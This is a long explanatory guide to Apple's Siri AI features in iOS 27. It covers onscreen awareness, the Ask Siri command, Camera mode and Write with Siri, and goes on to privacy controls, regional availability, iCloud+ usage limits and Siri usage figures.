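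The same person could ask by voice, leaving the photo on the screen, holding down the side button and saying, "Where was this photo taken?" Siri then relies on onscreen awareness, its ability to use what is on the screen when answering. According to MacRumors, it can read text and analyse images there, and it can identify where a photo was taken if the photo contains something recognisable. But Siri has to work out what "this" refers to, which is easier with one large photo than with nine small ones on a page.

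Selecting something before asking Siri often doesn't help. "Translate this menu" and "Explain what this chart is showing", two of MacRumors' sample questions, work well enough by voice if the menu or chart fills the screen. In Apple's example, the user starts from a text message about a potluck, talks through what to bring with Siri, then adds a recipe to the Notes app. The Ask Siri command is more useful for one part of the screen, such as a single clause of a contract, or for a file the user hasn't opened.

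### Screenshots and the camera

To ask about something on screen that has no pop-up menu, such as a moment in a video, a person can take a screenshot by quickly pressing the side button and the volume up button together. They can then ask about the image even after the video has moved on. The screenshot appears with controls for asking a question and for searching, and sometimes a suggested action between them. Cassinelli's *How to use Visual Intelligence on iPhone* quotes Apple's example of turning a flyer or an invitation into a calendar event.

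The iPad has the same feature in its screenshots. On the Mac, a keyboard shortcut lets people select something on the display and type a question about it, much like control-clicking.

Siri mode in the Camera app is for things that aren't on the screen. Gurman (2026) reported the plan in April in *Apple Plans a Siri Camera Mode and Upgraded Visual AI*, including tools for scanning nutrition labels and capturing contact details. In the finished version, people open Camera and tap Siri, or click and hold the Camera Control, a button on the side of most recent iPhones. Then they take a picture and Siri responds to it.

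Siri mode in the Camera app can tell people what they are about to eat and how many calories it contains, according to MacRumors' *iPhone Camera App Gets New Mode in iOS 27* (2026). In the United States, it can also help them split the bill through Apple Cash, Apple's payment service. Siri can identify certain plants and animals when the user points the camera at them, without taking a picture, according to Kagui's *How to Use Siri Mode in Camera App on iPhone* (2026).

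Siri mode builds on Visual Intelligence, Apple's image-recognition feature, which people can also open from the Lock Screen, Control Center or the Action button on the side of the phone. Siri mode arrived on the iPad with the first beta of iPadOS 27.3 on 3 November.

### Whole web pages, but perhaps not links

Onscreen awareness misses most of a long web page because it covers only what is visible. The second beta of iOS 27.3 addresses this with a Safari feature called "Ask About Page", which lets Siri use the entire page. In MacRumors' example, someone looking at a restaurant's long menu asks for all the gluten-free options. *What's New in iOS 27.3 Beta 2* (Levytam, 2026) also lists full-page context among the additions.

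Pasting a link into a conversation may not work as well. *Siri AI* (Schwarzenbach, 2026) reported in June that Apple had added an instruction in the second beta of iOS 27 telling Siri that it could not access the content behind a web address, even if the user supplied the address and asked for a summary. Schwarzenbach, relying on 9to5Mac for the wording, took this to mean that Apple wanted Siri to avoid other people's intellectual property and focus on helping with personal information.

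Ask About Page makes that explanation less convincing, since the restaurant's menu is also someone else's work. Apple may distinguish between pages the user has opened and pages Siri would have to fetch. It is unconfirmed whether the released version still refuses links. If it does, people with iOS 27.3 can open the page in Safari and ask about it there.

### What developers have to do

If the command works in any app, as MacRumors describes, developers may not need to do anything for Siri to answer a question about selected text or a picture. They have to do more work for Siri to find things elsewhere in the app or act on them.

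According to Apple's June announcement, Siri can draw on personal information in other companies' apps only if developers connect those apps to Spotlight. If a travel app adds its bookings to the Spotlight index, for example, Siri could find a confirmation number without the user opening the app. A missing connection might explain why Siri couldn't find the Engadget reviewer's delivery messages in Gmail.

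Actions need separate support, because Siri can add photos to an album or move a meeting only if the app offers that function to the system. MacRumors calls these functions App Actions and explains that a software component called the app toolbox identifies which of them might help with a request. Developers could already describe such functions with App Intents, a programming framework that Apple introduced in 2022 and uses in its Shortcuts app. Cassinelli notes that developers can also connect their apps to Visual Intelligence.

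Sources seem to differ on when this support arrived. Lovejoy (2026), in *Siri AI can pull info from third-party apps*, reported on 7 July that Siri could already do this in the third beta of iOS 27. But according to Hardy, developers could only begin connecting their apps to Siri AI with the iOS 27.3 beta in November. Both could be right if the summer beta could only look up information and the November beta added actions, but this is a guess.

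Siri can do more in Apple's own apps than in other companies' apps. In iOS 27.3 and its Mac counterpart, it can complete more complex tasks in 15 Apple apps, including Calendar, Mail, Notes and Photos, and people can ask Siri what it can do in each. Someone who asks about a recipe in another company's cooking app may therefore get a good answer and be able to save it in Notes, but Siri may not be able to add the recipe to the cooking app's own favourites.

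### What stays on the device

The Spotlight index and the app toolbox run entirely on the device, according to Apple's announcement. The AI models that interpret a request and write the answer run partly on the device and partly on Private Cloud Compute, Apple's server system for AI requests. Apple promises that these servers do not store personal data, that no one, including Apple, can access it, and that outside experts can verify this.

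The index stays on the phone, but the content it finds may not. If someone asks Siri to find the lease their landlord emailed and explain one of its terms, Siri searches for the lease on the phone. If a model on a server then explains it, the relevant text has to be sent to that server. A photo sent with Ask Siri also has to leave the phone if a model on a server processes it.

Users can't tell from the screen whether Siri handled a request on the phone or on a server, according to *iOS 27.2 的 Siri AI 排除 App 設定* (2026), a Chinese-language guide from the privacy site anoni.net.

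Private Cloud Compute used to run only in Apple's own data centres, but MacRumors reports that Apple is expanding it to Google's, where it runs on Nvidia hardware. Apple's promise about how the system treats data applies in both places, so people who trusted it before now have to trust that it holds in Google's data centres too.

Searches for similar pictures are subject to the search provider's own terms and privacy policies, according to Apple's guide to Visual Intelligence. The choice between asking and searching can determine which company receives the picture, though the two may seem alike to someone using the camera.

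### Keeping an app out of Siri's reach

When Siri AI came out in September, neither users nor developers could block onscreen awareness for a particular app. Short of giving up Siri AI, the most users could do was turn off the Show Content in Search setting, one app at a time.

Apple added a better control in iOS 27.2. In Settings, the user taps Siri, then Excluded Apps, then Add Apps, and chooses the apps that Siri, Search and suggestions may not read. Klosowski (2026), in *Victory! You Can Now Exclude Apps from Siri AI*, welcomed the setting on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group that had campaigned for it. Excluding an app also turns off onscreen awareness there. If the user excludes a messaging app, Siri can no longer read its messages aloud or reply to them.

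Excluded Apps helps only people who know about it and choose to use it. Signal, an encrypted messaging app, wanted protection for everyone. On 20 November, Whittaker (2026) announced in *Signal is Serious About Protecting Your Privacy* that the app would prevent screenshots on iOS 27, because assistants capture what is on the screen to answer questions about it. Encryption can't prevent this because it protects a message on its way between phones, but the phone has to decrypt it before anyone can read it.

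Signal's new "Block Siri AI" setting is on by default (Klosowski, 2026, *Signal Moves to Block AI Agents*). It also covers the preview that appears when people switch between apps, but users can't take ordinary screenshots of their chats unless they turn it off. It is unconfirmed whether the setting also stops the Ask Siri command, which takes a selected item rather than a picture of the screen. People who want both kinds of protection can also add Signal to Excluded Apps.

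On the Mac, that is the only option. Signal found no reliable way to block screenshots there, according to *Signal's screenshot blocking against operating system AI assistants, and its limits* (2026), also from anoni.net. Another gap, which Whittaker acknowledges, is that an assistant might be able to get at messages through files already stored on the device.

Whittaker writes that captured messages are stored and made available to whatever database or server the assistant uses. This may not contradict Apple's promise about Private Cloud Compute, because Whittaker is also describing Google's and Microsoft's systems, and the post gives no example of Apple's servers keeping a Signal message. Whittaker also complains that the companies document their systems so poorly that Signal had to investigate for months.

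Signal's stronger objection is that Apple decides how much privacy a Signal chat gets. Even if Apple's servers work exactly as promised, Signal can't offer its users a guarantee of its own. Whittaker wants Apple, Google and Microsoft to give developers a simple way to opt their apps out of AI access without disabling screenshots for everyone. Whittaker says Apple and Google are discussing the problem with Signal.

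A developer opt-out would also help protect group chats, which no user can do alone. One member who uses a Mac, or who has turned the block off, can expose everyone's messages. If that person asks Siri to summarise a chat with disappearing messages, the summary could stay in the Siri app after the messages have gone.

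## The "Write with Siri" button on the keyboard

Write with Siri lets the user describe text in ordinary words and have Siri draft or edit it in the field where they are typing. The Ask Siri command is instead for questions about something that already exists. When Siri AI is on, Write with Siri replaces the Writing Tools panel.

### From a shortcut to a replacement

The keyboard option that Gurman described in March was only a shortcut to Writing Tools. By 18 May, Gurman (2026) was reporting in *Apple Readies AI Writing Help, App Shortcuts and Wallpapers for iOS 27* that Apple was expanding the tools and tying them to Siri, partly to catch up with Google and Samsung. According to MacRumors, the new version would rewrite and generate more text than the old one. The May report mentioned both a "Write With Siri" toggle above the keyboard and a "Help Me Write" option.

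When Apple announced Siri AI on 8 June, it said people could describe a draft or a change and have Siri write it, but it did not mention a keyboard button. The button arrived two weeks later in the second developer beta, according to 9to5Mac's *iOS 27 beta 2 includes Write with Siri*. Tapping it started a request to Siri, and the old panel was gone.

The "Help Me Write" label is unconfirmed, but the same beta included the idea behind it. With a text field open, a user could ask Siri aloud for a change, and Siri used onscreen awareness to work out which text they meant.

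Apple kept the name Write with Siri in the released software. It advertises the feature for composing and editing text "virtually anywhere you type", and for sending messages. In its iPhone guide, Apple also mentions summaries and suggests asking Siri to write a trip itinerary. Neither description covers the keyboard button, so the details of where it appears and what it opens come from the June and August test versions.

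### What the button does in each situation

When a text field is empty, "Write with Siri" appears prominently in the suggestions bar, the strip above the keys that normally suggests the next word. Tapping it expands an input field from the Dynamic Island, where the user describes the text they want.

Once the user starts typing, the prompt shrinks to a Siri button beside the three usual word suggestions. The user can tap it and ask for a change to what they have written, such as a different style for the whole document. Siri makes the change, then opens a panel at the bottom of the screen where the user can compare the text before and after, undo the change, or tap "Edit with Siri" to ask for another.

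The comparison is worth opening because Siri makes its edits before the user approves them. An altered date or a missing sentence is easy to overlook in a long document.

When the user selects some text, the Siri button appears in line with it, according to iThinkDifferent's *iOS 27 Beta 2 Puts Write with Siri Right on Your Keyboard*. This is the closest match to how Writing Tools worked. The user can have Siri rewrite only that passage, or ask how it sounds without changing it.

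The two articles differ slightly on where this works. iThinkDifferent says it works in any app that uses the standard iOS keyboard, while 9to5Mac says it works in most apps that use the system's standard text components. 9to5Mac's description is safer, since an app can show Apple's keyboard and still handle text in its own way. People using another company's keyboard presumably don't see the prompt.

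### Writing one email

Intriago (2026), in *Write Emails Using Siri AI*, went through the process on an iPhone 15 Pro in August, three weeks before the release. Here are those steps applied to an invented email, in which someone asks their manager to move a meeting:

1. In the Mail app, they start a new email, fill in the manager's address and a subject line, and tap the body of the email.
2. They tap Write with Siri.
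3. They type, "Ask to move Thursday's meeting to Friday because I'm at the dentist. Polite and short." They could also tap the microphone and say it.
4. They tap the search icon on the keyboard. If they speak the request, Siri starts as soon as they stop talking.
5. Siri writes the email.
6. The manager doesn't need to know about the dentist, so they select the text, tap Rewrite and then tap Edit with Siri.
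7. They type, "Just say I have an appointment."
8. Siri revises the email. They read it through and send it, or ask Siri to send it.

The search icon in the fourth step is an odd symbol for starting a draft. It probably appears because the request uses the same kind of field as Search or Ask.

In this example the user supplies all the facts, but Write with Siri can also draw on the same personal information as the rest of Siri AI. For instance, the user could ask Siri to suggest a time when their calendar is free. This saves them from looking it up, but Siri could get the time wrong, and they wouldn't notice that just by rereading the email, as they would a clumsy sentence.

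The button is also optional, since people can invoke Siri from the Home Screen or any app and ask it to draft an email. If an email is already open, they can say "Write a quick response to this email", one of MacRumors' sample requests.

### Compared with Writing Tools

Writing Tools already accepted some requests in the user's own words. The panel is still in iPadOS 27, where Apple's *iPad User Guide* lists a "Describe a change" field alongside the preset buttons. Writing Tools could also draft text from scratch, but it relied on ChatGPT to do so, and people had to open the panel, swipe up and tap Compose.

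| Task | Writing Tools | Write with Siri |
|---|---|---|
| Write a first draft | Open the panel, tap Compose and describe the text to ChatGPT | Tap the prompt and describe the text to Siri |
| Make a passage sound more professional | Select it, open the panel and tap Professional | Ask Siri for a more professional tone |
| Make some other change | Select the text, open the panel and use "Describe a change" | Describe the change to Siri |
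| Check spelling and grammar | Select the text, open the panel and tap Proofread | Ask Siri to proofread it |
| Shorten a long text | Tap Summarize or Key Points | Ask Siri for a summary |

The biggest improvement, in the first row, is that someone with an empty email sees the prompt immediately and can get a draft without ChatGPT. Siri can also comment on a draft, a feature Apple lists for Siri AI but not among the panel's options.

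Editing a selected passage is hardly any quicker than it was with the old panel. In Intriago's August test, the user selected the text, tapped Rewrite, tapped Edit with Siri and then described the change. The old method also took four steps, with the user opening the panel and tapping "Describe a change" between selecting the text and describing the change. The new method saves a step when the request covers everything in the field, because the user doesn't have to select anything first.

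People who relied on the presets lose the most. Instead of tapping Professional or Concise, they now have to type a sentence, which is slower on a phone, or say it aloud, which is awkward in an open office. The buttons also showed people what they could ask for. Someone who had never thought of asking for a list of key points might have tried a button for it, but an empty field doesn't suggest it.

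Three preset tones can't cover much of what people want to say. A complaint to an airline may need to be firm about the refund but friendly to the person reading it, and no preset offered that.

Heavy users may also run into Apple's daily limits on features that rely on its servers, including Siri AI. The limits vary with demand and the complexity of the request, and Apple plans to sell expanded access later. The old panel's instructions also include a warning about limits, but a person who asks Siri for a dozen small revisions in a row may use up more of the allowance than they expect.

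### Who still has the old panel

In the second beta, Apple removed Writing Tools only where Siri AI is on. It still offers the panel to "users without Siri AI writing support". That includes people who have stayed with Siri Classic and people with a supported device whose language or region does not yet have Siri AI.

An app can include its own Writing Tools button, in a toolbar for example, and checks whether Writing Tools is available before showing it. In *UIWritingToolsCoordinator isWritingToolsAvailable Functionality on iOS 27*, a thread on Apple's developer forum, an Apple engineer explained that the system reports Writing Tools as unavailable only if the device can't run it or Siri AI is enabled. The engineer said the button is hidden when Siri AI is enabled because Siri AI "offers broader functionality".

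As a result, turning on Siri AI can make a familiar button vanish from an app that hasn't changed. The change makes sense in terms of abilities, since Siri can do what the panel did, but it doesn't account for people who preferred the panel because it was quick. To get the presets back, they have to give up Siri AI.

### Matching the way the user writes to each person

In Mail and Messages, Siri can imitate how the user normally writes to a particular recipient, including tone and punctuation. In Apple's example, if someone usually sends their manager short bullet points, Siri drafts an email to the manager in the same style.

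So the polite request to move Thursday's meeting might come out as two bullet points. It is unconfirmed whether Siri follows the user's habit or the instruction when the two conflict. A first email to a stranger is also difficult, because Siri has no earlier messages to that person to learn from.

Imitation is most useful when the user wants to sound the way they always do. It helps less when they have been too blunt with a colleague, because they would have to notice the problem and ask for a different tone.

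Apple has announced style matching only for these two apps. Someone who emails their manager from the Gmail app can still ask Siri for a draft, but they have to describe the style themselves.

Smart Reply, which suggests short answers to incoming messages, now also draws on the user's writing style, according to MacRumors' *Apple Intelligence Gains Smarter Writing Tools in iOS 27* (2026). The user picks a ready-made reply instead of describing one. Apple lists the personalised version as part of Apple Intelligence in general, so people who keep Siri Classic should get it. In Messages it works only in English.

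### Proofreading without asking

Unlike Write with Siri, automatic proofreading checks spelling and grammar as the user types and offers corrections without being asked, including in most third-party apps. It doesn't draft anything or change the tone. The user still has to ask Siri for broader checks, such as whether an email answers all of a customer's questions.

Apple introduced Write with Siri and automatic proofreading together, so they are easy to confuse. In June Apple wrote that "Siri now automatically proofreads", and iThinkDifferent counted proofreading as one of the four functions of Write with Siri. Since the release, Apple has listed "Proofread as you type" separately and credited it to Apple Intelligence. Someone with Siri Classic on a supported iPhone should therefore have automatic proofreading along with the old panel's Proofread button.

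According to the May report, the checker would show suggested revisions beside the original text in a translucent menu that slides up from the bottom of the screen. Users could accept or reject each suggestion, approve or ignore all of them, or pause the checking. MacRumors compared it to Grammarly, a popular writing assistant. Apple has confirmed that the feature makes suggestions, but the menu and the pause option are unconfirmed in the released version.

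One reader commented under that article that proofreading should fix an email automatically when the user pressed Send. Another was appalled by the idea of AI rewriting an email that was already correct. Suggestions are the better choice because, as the second reader's objection implies, an automatic fix on sending would leave the user no chance to catch a bad change.

### What Apple says about the data

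To match someone's style, Siri needs some information about what they have written before. Apple's promise not to store personal data on its servers covers this feature and the rest of Siri AI.

That promise is general, and Apple did not explain in the announcement which messages Siri learns from, how far back it goes, or whether it keeps a description of how the user writes to each person. These details matter more for writing style than for most requests, because a record of how someone addresses their manager, doctor and former partner would be revealing even without the messages.

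Usage limits apply to features that rely on server models, and Apple attaches a warning about them to Write with Siri but not to "Proofread as you type". This suggests that Write with Siri uses a server for at least some drafts. Proofreading may run entirely on the phone, but Apple has not confirmed this.

When people used Compose in the old panel, ChatGPT wrote the draft, and they could choose whether to include all of their text or only a selection. Write with Siri sends the request to Apple's assistant instead.

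### Reactions, and whether people can hide it

The case for a prominent button is that many people never found the old tools. One reader commenting on MacRumors' May article guessed that 80% of iPhone owners didn't know Apple's AI features existed. Gurman had made a similar point in March. Another reader replied that they knew about the features but refused to use them.

For that second reader, a prompt in every empty text field advertises something they have already turned down. The most popular comment under MacRumors' June article, with seven votes, was "Please tell me all of this can be turned off". A former news reporter and editor threatened to leave Apple if it couldn't be turned off. Others thought proofreading was useful and wanted a separate switch for each feature. These readers were reacting to the announcement, two weeks before the prompt appeared on the keyboard, so their comments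 show what some people feared, not how the button works.

In *Writing tools*, a post on Apple's developer forum, someone who had used the new version complained that it was unstable. The tools sometimes appeared on the keyboard, sometimes in a menu, and sometimes not at all. The user asked Apple to bring back the separate menu, which had worked well for them. Ziqiao Chen, an Apple employee, replied by asking for a bug report with steps to reproduce the problem. This is one person's report, so we can't tell how common the fault is, but a button that moves is especially annoying on a keyboard, where people tap by habit.

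It is unconfirmed whether iOS 27 has a switch that hides only the Write with Siri prompt. Apple's *Type with the onscreen keyboard on iPhone* gives predictive text and auto-correction as examples of features that people can turn off. The prompt shares a bar with the word suggestions, so turning off predictive text might remove the prompt, but it would also remove the suggestions.

Going back to Siri Classic should remove the prompt, because Write with Siri is part of Siri AI. A MacRumors reader doubted that people could still turn off Apple Intelligence entirely. Apple's support page on Siri mentions people who have turned it off, but the page also covers older software, which did have that option.

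## Who has the new controls, and which assistant answers

The swipe, the Ask Siri command and Write with Siri are all part of Siri AI, which needs a recent iPhone, a supported language and a region where Apple offers it. After installing iOS 27, the owner also has to turn Siri AI on. With iOS 27.3, how often people can use these controls may depend on how much they pay for iCloud storage.

### Which iPhones qualify

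iOS 27 runs on the same iPhones as iOS 26, going back to the iPhone 11 of 2019, according to Thurrott's *Apple Reveals New Siri AI and Other Software Updates* (2026). Siri AI needs a model that supports Apple Intelligence.

| iPhone | iOS 27 | Siri AI |
|---|---|---|
| SE (second and third generation) | Yes | No |
| All models of the iPhone 11, 12, 13 and 14 | Yes | No |
| 15 and 15 Plus | Yes | No |
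| 15 Pro and 15 Pro Max | Yes | Yes |
| All models of the iPhone 16 and 17, including the 16e and 17e | Yes | Yes |
| iPhone Air, 18 Pro, 18 Pro Max and iPhone Duo | Yes | Yes |

Of the 34 models that can run iOS 27, 19 cannot run Siri AI. The iPhone 14 Pro and the standard iPhone 15 have a Dynamic Island but not the new Siri.

Memory is probably the obstacle for the iPhone 15, which has 6 GB. MacRumors gives 8 GB as the minimum for a device to run Siri AI itself. Apple says Apple Intelligence also takes up as much as 8 GB of storage on most supported iPhones and 14 GB on the newest and most powerful ones, so someone with a nearly full phone may have to delete things first.

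### Languages

Siri AI came out in English on 14 September. On 26 October, iOS 27.2 added French, Japanese, Korean, Portuguese and Spanish (Blake, 2026, *Siri AI Now Works in French and Four More Languages*). Apple plans to add traditional Chinese, Norwegian, Turkish and Vietnamese with iOS 27.3 (mobiFlip, 2026, *Deutsch ist nicht dabei*). German is not on either list.

Apple's list of languages for Apple Intelligence is longer, with 16 entries, including German. Someone in Zurich whose iPhone is set to German can therefore use some Apple Intelligence features but not Siri AI. To get Siri AI, they would have to switch both the phone and Siri to a language such as French or English, which also changes the language of menus throughout the phone.

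### The European Union

Apple does not offer Siri AI on iPhones and iPads in the EU. It explained why on the day it announced the assistant, in *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* (2026). The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law that requires the largest technology companies to open their platforms to competitors.

Apple says regulators would require it to give any rival assistant access to private data and control over other apps as soon as Siri AI launched, without the protections users need. It proposed an intermediary called Trusted System Agent to let other assistants safely use the same features as Siri AI. Apple wanted to launch Siri AI in the EU while introducing the intermediary over 18 months. It says the European Commission, which enforces the law, rejected this plan and all of Apple's other proposals.

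The Commission blames Apple. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier told journalists that Apple was "simply unable to develop interoperability solutions" that met the EU's privacy and security standards (quoted in Pixel Envy, *Siri A.I. Will Not Be Available on E.U. iPhones and iPads*). Interoperability here means that other companies' assistants can work with the iPhone much as Siri does. The Commission later published a Q&A page that differs considerably from Apple's account, according to *Siri AI en Europe* (Lefebvre, 2026).

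Both sides appeal to privacy, but they also seem to disagree about timing. Under Apple's plan, rivals could have waited up to 18 months for abilities that Siri AI had at launch, which is awkward under a law meant to help competitors. Apple's security worry is also reasonable, because an attacker who hijacked an assistant with access to messages and purchases could do a lot of damage. Apple's claim that regulators want "nearly unlimited access" for any AI system is harder to accept, because it comes from one party to the dispute.

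On 30 June Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's technology chief, held a video call with Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU tech chief and Tim Cook hold ‘constructive’ talks*, reported that the talks were "constructive" but that Siri AI stayed blocked. On 27 October mobiFlip reported that iOS 27.2 had not changed this. Whether the Commission and Apple have made progress since then is unconfirmed.

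A French speaker in Montreal can therefore use Siri AI on an iPhone, while one in Paris needs a Mac or a Vision Pro. The Commission has designated iOS and iPadOS under the DMA but not macOS, which probably explains the difference.

Apple's main announcement on 8 June included Apple Watch owners in the EU among those who would get Siri AI. But its statement on the DMA the same day excluded them, because the watch needs a paired iPhone with Siri AI. The exclusion is more believable because Apple gave a technical reason for it.

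EU iPhone owners still get other parts of Apple Intelligence, including the new photo editing tools. Apple's exclusion covers only the 27 member states, not the United Kingdom, Switzerland or Norway.

Apple has not made clear whether Siri AI keeps working when people travel. It promises that Apple Intelligence keeps working in other regions, but does not mention Siri AI. The MacStories reviewer used the Camera app's Siri mode in Italy in July, so being in the EU did not always block the test version.

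### China

In June Apple announced that Siri AI would not be available in China while the company worked through regulatory requirements. According to Apple, Apple Intelligence as a whole does not work on devices bought in mainland China. On a device bought elsewhere, it stops working only if the owner is in mainland China and has an Apple Account registered there. A visitor with a phone bought in Canada and a Canadian account should keep the features.

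Apple expects to offer Chinese customers a core set of Apple Intelligence features first, on phones they already own as well as new ones. The newer features will have to wait for regulators, so the new Siri controls might not arrive in China when Apple Intelligence does.

### Turning Siri AI on

Someone with a supported iPhone opens Settings and taps Siri, then Try Siri AI (Beta). They choose a voice, register their own and review the privacy settings, according to a November article on the Japanese site 男子ハック.

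At first, this only put people on a waitlist. According to 9to5Mac, many people reported waiting one to two weeks during the summer tests, and Settings showed only "Joined Waitlist". The queue probably helped Apple work out how much server capacity it needed. In the seventh beta, Apple added code for telling each person how long they might wait. Wankhede (2026) reports in *Why is there a waitlist for Siri AI in iOS 27?* that the waitlist was still slowing access a week after the public release.

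Apple relaxed the rule in early November. The download now starts automatically once someone opts in, and Apple uses the waitlist only at times of high demand. AppleInsider's *Siri AI waitlist is (mostly) a thing of the past* (2026) reports that the site's staff got in immediately when they tried it on 6 November. A queue could return, for example when iOS 27.3 opens Siri AI to speakers of four more languages.

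### Going back to Siri Classic

Apple's instructions for returning to Siri Classic are under "Turn off Siri" in the iPhone User Guide. In Settings, the user taps Siri, then Turn On Siri, then Use Siri Classic. The Turn On Siri button presumably appears only after the user has turned Siri off.

| Control | With Siri AI | With Siri Classic |
|---|---|---|
| "Siri" or "Hey Siri", side button, headphones | Start a request | Start a request |
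| Swipe down from the top centre | Opens Search or Ask | Opens Notification Center |
| Ask Siri in pop-up menus | Available | Lost |
| Siri mode in the Camera app | Available | Lost |
| Asking Siri about a screenshot | Available | Lost |
| Writing help | Write with Siri | Writing Tools |

People also lose the Siri app, which Apple counts as part of Siri AI. It is unconfirmed whether their saved conversations reappear if they switch back to Siri AI.

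The choice applies to all the new controls together. Apple has no separate switch for the swipe, so someone who dislikes it but likes asking about photos has to keep or give up both.

### Daily limits in iOS 27.3

At its September event, Apple confirmed that some features would have usage limits and that most plans for iCloud+, its paid online storage, would include more access, according to 9to5Mac. The second beta of iOS 27.3, on 16 November, introduced these limits by giving each device a free daily allowance, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI Gets a Daily Limit in iOS 27.3 Beta* (2026).

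Simple commands such as setting a timer or sending a message do not count toward the daily limit, according to gen-ai.news' *Apple is testing daily usage limits for more complex Siri AI interactions* (2026). The site summarizes other outlets' news, so its list is only a rough guide. The distinction makes sense, though, because a limit on server use need not cover work the phone does itself.

Apple has called the allowance "generous" without giving a number, according to Gizchina's *Siri AI's 20-Token Daily Limit, Is it too small?* (2026). On 26 November, a leaker known as pdfu, who searches Apple's test software for unannounced details, published a figure of 20 tokens a day for each device. A token here permits one request to Private Cloud Compute.

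凤凰网's *iOS 27.3前瞻苹果AI限额* (2026) explains how the permits work, based on pdfu's findings:

1. The phone contacts a service that knows who the user is and checks how much of the allowance is left. This service does not learn what the user asked.
2. The service sends back a batch of single-use tokens, usually five, which the phone stores.
3. The phone spends one each time it sends a request to the servers. The token proves that the user has some allowance left without identifying them.
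4. When the batch runs out, the phone asks for more.

One question can take several tokens. Finding a nearby bookshop that was open used two, and a complex task might use three. At two tokens per question, the daily allowance of 20 would cover ten questions. If a draft and a revision take one token each, the email about Thursday's meeting would use two tokens.

Tokens stay on the device that requested them, so someone who runs out on an iPhone may still be able to ask Siri on an iPad. Image Playground, Apple's image generator, has its own limit of ten a day.

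iCloud+ raises the allowance by up to 20 times, depending on the plan. Levytam (2026), in *How Siri AI's Daily Limits Work in iOS 27.3*, separates these increases, which Apple has published, from the leaked figure of 20 tokens. In the table, pdfu supplied the totals for the free allowance and the 2 TB plan, and the others come from multiplying 20 by Apple's maximum increase.

| iCloud+ storage | US price per month | Increase | Siri AI tokens a day, if the leak is right |
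|---|---|---|---|
| None or 50 GB | Free or the cheapest plan | None | 20 |
| 200 GB | $2.99 | Up to 2 times | Up to 40 |
| 2 TB | $9.99 | Up to 5 times | 100 |
| 6 TB | $29.99 | Up to 10 times | Up to 200 |
| 12 TB | $59.99 | Up to 20 times | Up to 400 |

Existing subscribers pay nothing extra for the increase. In the United Kingdom, however, iCloud+ plans will not include it, according to MacRumors.

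The free allowance would be a steep cut if the earlier limit was 320 requests a day, as Chawake (2026) reports in *Siri AI daily limits could plunge by up to 94%*. Few people would have noticed a limit that high. Both figures come from a leak, and Apple can change the allowance before or after it releases iOS 27.3. The limits also vary with demand, so even a correct number might not apply every day.

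MacRumors reports that someone who reaches the limit sees an option, presumably to buy a larger iCloud+ plan, since the same beta introduces paid upgrades. The exact message is unconfirmed. It is also unconfirmed whether Siri can still try to answer using only the models on the phone, which matters most to people in the UK, who cannot raise their limit through iCloud+.

### Choosing ChatGPT or Gemini instead

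Bloomberg reported in March that Apple would open Siri to rival assistants, and in May that people would be able to pick ChatGPT or Google's Gemini from the search bar. If both assistants had shipped there, people could swipe from the top of the screen to reach whichever one they preferred.

ChatGPT is the only outside assistant in Apple's November list of Apple Intelligence features. Apple had already connected it to Siri in December 2024, with iOS 18.2. Once people turned on the connection in Settings, they could begin a request with "Ask ChatGPT", and Siri could offer to pass on questions that ChatGPT might answer better.

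Apple lists this ChatGPT extension among the features that work with iOS 26 and later, in regions where OpenAI offers ChatGPT. That suggests the extension remains in iOS 27, though Siri AI may use it differently. Neither a choice of assistants in the search bar nor a Gemini extension is confirmed.

Apple used the technology behind Google's Gemini to develop its own new models, so a question to Siri AI goes to an assistant that Apple runs and Google helped to build. The question does not go to the Gemini app, and the user's Gemini conversations do not appear in Siri.

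Apple's instructions for the swipe, the Ask Siri command and the Camera app's Siri mode include no step for choosing an assistant other than Siri. Someone who wants to ask ChatGPT about a photo can still open the ChatGPT app and add the photo there, but that is less convenient than starting from the photo.

On the keyboard, returning to Siri Classic brings back Writing Tools, and probably its option to have ChatGPT write a draft.

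Trusted System Agent would go much further than the ChatGPT extension by letting other assistants use the same features as Siri AI. But Apple designed it for devices in the EU, so an agreement with the Commission might not give people elsewhere the same choice.

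## How the changes affect the way people use Siri

Before iOS 27, most people said Siri's name or held a button, then spoke their request. Siri AI also lets them start from whatever they are reading, photographing or typing, usually without speaking. They still have to ask, and John Ternus, who became Apple's chief executive in September, described Siri AI as "primarily request-based today" (Rijo, 2026, *Apple's AI research lifts its quarterly costs by up to 13%*).

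Apple has not published how often people use each control, so nobody outside the company can measure whether the new ones have led people to use Siri more. The available evidence consists of totals for the whole of Siri, surveys from before the release, and individual accounts.

### The ways to start a request

In this table, a silent method lets the user ask without speaking. The fourth column describes Siri AI, except in the last row.

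| Method | What the user does | Silent? | What Siri can use besides the words | With Siri Classic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wake phrase | Says "Siri" or "Hey Siri" | No | The screen | Yes |
| Side button | Holds it and speaks | No | The screen | Yes |
| Wired EarPods | Holds the centre or call button and speaks | No | The screen, if the phone is in use | Yes |
| Search or Ask | Swipes down from the top centre and types | Yes | The screen | No |
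| Ask Siri | Touches and holds an item, then chooses the command | Yes | The selected item | No |
| Screenshot | Presses the side and volume up buttons, then taps the question control | Yes | The screenshot | No |
| Siri mode in Camera | Opens Camera and taps Siri, or holds the Camera Control | Yes | The picture | No |
| Write with Siri | Taps the prompt on the keyboard and describes the text | Yes | The text in the field | No |
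| Siri app | Opens the app and types | Yes | Attached photos and documents | No |
| Type to Siri | Double-taps the bottom edge and types | Yes | Usually nothing | Yes, once switched on |

Most of the table follows Apple's user guide and support page. The keyboard row follows the account of the June beta by 9to5Mac (2026).

People can use Ask Siri without speaking. According to Apple's support page, the command opens the Search or Ask field, where they can type a question. On a Mac, they type directly in the menu.

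People who keep Siri Classic have only one way to reach Siri without speaking, and it is the hardest to find. People with Siri AI have six, but all of them require a free hand and a look at the screen, so they don't help someone who is driving or kneading dough.

### What Apple has counted

On 9 September, five days before iOS 27 came out, an Apple vice president announced that people made over 2.5 billion requests to Siri every day, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Apple* (2026). Ternus gave analysts the same figure on 2 November. Either use had barely changed or Apple was repeating the September figure. A 1% rise would add 25 million requests a day but wouldn't change the rounded total.

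The total also combines all versions of Siri. Rijo notes that Apple did not disclose how many people use Siri AI, what share of devices run it, or how often people use the features that depend on servers.

In January, Apple had about 2.5 billion active devices, so Siri gets an average of roughly one request per device per day. Many people must make none, because anyone who sets three timers while cooking dinner makes three requests, the daily average for three devices.

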